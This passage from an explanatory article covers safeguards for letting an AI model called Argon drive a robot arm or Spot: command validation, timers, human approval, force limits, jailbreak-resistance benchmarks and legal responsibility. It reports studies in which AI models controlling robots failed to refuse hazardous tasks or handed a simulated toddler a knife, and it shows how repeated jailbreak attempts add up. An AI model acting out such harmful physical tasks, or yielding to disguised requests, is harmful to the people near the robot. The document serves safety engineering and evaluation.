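The server should also reject invalid commands, such as those with unknown names, missing numbers or a distance of 24 metres instead of 24 centimetres. Rejecting a bad value is better than changing it to the nearest allowed one, because a silent change hides the mistake from Argon and the developer. The server should check for repeated commands too, because a 6 cm `move_by` could run twice and move the arm 12 cm if the harness loses a reply and resends the request. Giving each command a unique number lets the server ignore the second copy.

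When replies stop, the robot needs a safe state to return to. This is easier if the server accepts only moves with an end point, because an arm told to move at a certain speed keeps going until another command arrives. Two timers are useful:

- The controller stops the arm if it hears nothing from the harness for a fraction of a second during a move.
- The harness ends the run if Argon hasn't replied after, say, 30 seconds, and discards any reply that arrives later, since it refers to an old picture.

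The right safe state depends on the task. An arm holding a mug should stay still with its gripper closed. If Spot has one foot on the bin pedal, it should put that foot back on the floor before doing anything else.

Human approval suits the few steps that could do real damage, such as the first grasp of a hot or heavy object, or Spot's first press on the pedal. Asking for approval twenty times per run is likely to make people click without looking. The person approving needs to see the exact command and where the gripper will go, ideally drawn over the camera picture. The two checking agents in Rao's Spot prompt don't replace human approval, because they are also AI models.

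A developer can test most of these layers without a robot. Agentpedia recommends starting Google's ER 2 sample with no hardware address and adding one only after a mock robot has passed authorisation and failure tests. The developer could then unplug the network cable while the real arm moves slowly without a load.

### A 6 cm move with 4 cm of room

Suppose the gripper is 4 cm above a surface and Argon sends `move_by(dz=-0.06, speed=0.04)`, a command to move down 6 cm at 4 cm/s. The result depends on whether the server has the correct height for the surface. In the second case below, someone has put a 3 cm board on the table, but the server still measures heights from the table underneath, so it records the gripper at 7 cm.

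| Layer | Server has the right height | Server doesn't know about the board |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid commands | Passes: the name and numbers are valid | Passes |
| Workspace | Rejects: the target is 2 cm below the table | Passes: the target appears to be 1 cm above the table |
| Collision check | Would also reject the move | Passes: the board isn't in the model |
| Human approval | Not needed | Likely to pass if the reviewer sees only the numbers |
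| Speed limit | Not needed | Keeps the descent at 4 cm/s |
| Force limit | Not needed | Stops the arm 0.3 seconds after it touches the board |
| Reply timer | Ends the run if Argon doesn't send a new command | Same |
| Emergency stop | Available | Needed if the force limit fails |

In the first case, the useful log entry is:

`z=0.040, dz=-0.060, target=-0.020, minimum=0.000, rejected`

The server should log the calculated target as well as the request, because a request to move down 6 cm looks ordinary on its own and the fault is visible only in the target.

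In the second case, the workspace entry looks fine, and the fault appears later:

`commanded=0.018, actual=0.030, lag=0.012, stopped`

The arm stopped at 3 cm, where the server had predicted no obstacle, so the developer should check for an unknown object or a wrong table height. The force limit here uses the 12 mm lag threshold from Rao's contact commands.

If the arm pushes with 20 newtons for each centimetre of lag, it stops at 24 newtons. Without that limit, it would reach 40 newtons 0.2 seconds later and keep pressing. A person who takes a second to react would hit the emergency stop too late to prevent the full force, but could still stop the arm from pressing.

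The same 6 cm can be correct in another command. Rao's sample `move_until_contact` uses `dz=-0.06` from a hover height of 4 cm, which puts the target 2 cm below the surface. The command has to aim past the surface because the lag can't grow to 12 mm otherwise. A server that rejected every target below the table would break contact detection. It should allow a small overshoot, such as 2 cm, for contact commands only, with a low speed and the lag check always on.

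### Judging whether an instruction is dangerous

An arm that slowly hands a knife to a toddler may stay within every limit on speed, force and position. To refuse, the model has to recognise the danger from what the object is and who is nearby. Google calls this semantic safety and tests it with the ASIMOV benchmarks.

Google introduced the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 with the original Gemini Robotics models and upgraded it that September with Gemini Robotics 1.5. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* turns accounts of injuries and lists of operating limits into realistic images and videos of scenes becoming unsafe, then tests whether models can spot the risk and call for an intervention. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Introduces Gemini Robotics 1.5 for Safer, Smarter Robots*, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 achieved state-of-the-art results on the upgraded tests.

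Timing matters as well as judgement. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model analyses a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and puts the last chance to intervene at 3.5 seconds. A model that took seven seconds to answer could identify the danger correctly but too late for anyone to intervene.

In July 2026, Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs other robot software. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. These results are for ER 2, so they don't show how Argon would perform.

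On 10 November, Google released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether models resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google separately reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Argon and 82% for ER 2, but didn't identify Argon's figure as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score. Argon's figure, which came with Gemini Robotics 2.5 that month, is the only robot safety figure published for the model.

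Taken at face value, these figures mean that disguised requests succeed 18% of the time against ER 2 and 0.5% of the time against Argon. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 against Argon would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

Jailbreak resistance also doesn't help when the model misunderstands an ordinary request. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were described in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30%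 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. But the difference between the text and robot results is a good reason to doubt that a high score on written questions carries over to controlling a robot.

Results on real arms are also discouraging. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which Robocurve gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials equally, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. A trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in the harmful act, because the arm could also fail at the task.

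None of the three was a Gemini model, so Argon might refuse more often. Until someone tests that, a developer shouldn't rely on refusals. Keeping knives, chemicals and hot objects out of the arm's reach works even when the model misreads the scene.

### Who is responsible

In its robotics documentation, Google warns that generative models make mistakes and that robots can cause damage, and it makes developers responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. That guidance is for the ER models, but the physical risks are the same with Argon.

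The formal restrictions also refer mainly to what Google calls "Robotics Models". Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 bars the use of these models in safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. It also requires users to exercise discretion before putting the models into production, commercial or public settings.

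It is less clear whether these restrictions apply to Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists it with the general Gemini models and has a separate list for robotics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse under three headings (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation), with no separate heading for harm done with a robot.

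Developers remain responsible even if Argon isn't a "Robotics Model". According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an AI-generated summary of the terms dated 23 March 2026, the terms make the developer solely responsible for all actions the service performs, ban safety-critical use of Robotics Models, and offer no warranty for those models' performance or safety on particular hardware. No person checked the summary, so developers should read the current terms before a trial. The cautious choice is to apply the Robotics Models restrictions to Argon too.

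The robot's manufacturer may have its own rules. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) says Spot isn't intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. Buyers of Spot's arm in the EU and UK must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against machinery safety law, for their intended applications before putting the arm into service. Those applications presumably include having Argon control it. Boston Dynamics also warns that programming individual joints through its research API can make Spot behave unexpectedly, so Argon should normally use Spot's higher-level commands.

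ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial arms, treats the arm, its tools and its surroundings as one system, so a safety certificate for the arm alone doesn't cover a harness that sends it commands from Argon. A developer working alone with a small arm behind a barrier may not need certification, but a company whose employees will work beside the robot will need a proper risk assessment.

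Google also requires developers using its Robotics Models to notify identifiable people and get their consent before they enter the area, because the models may send their images and voices to Google. It tells developers to limit this collection, for instance by blurring faces. In the mug task, pointing the wrist camera only at the table can avoid most of the problem.
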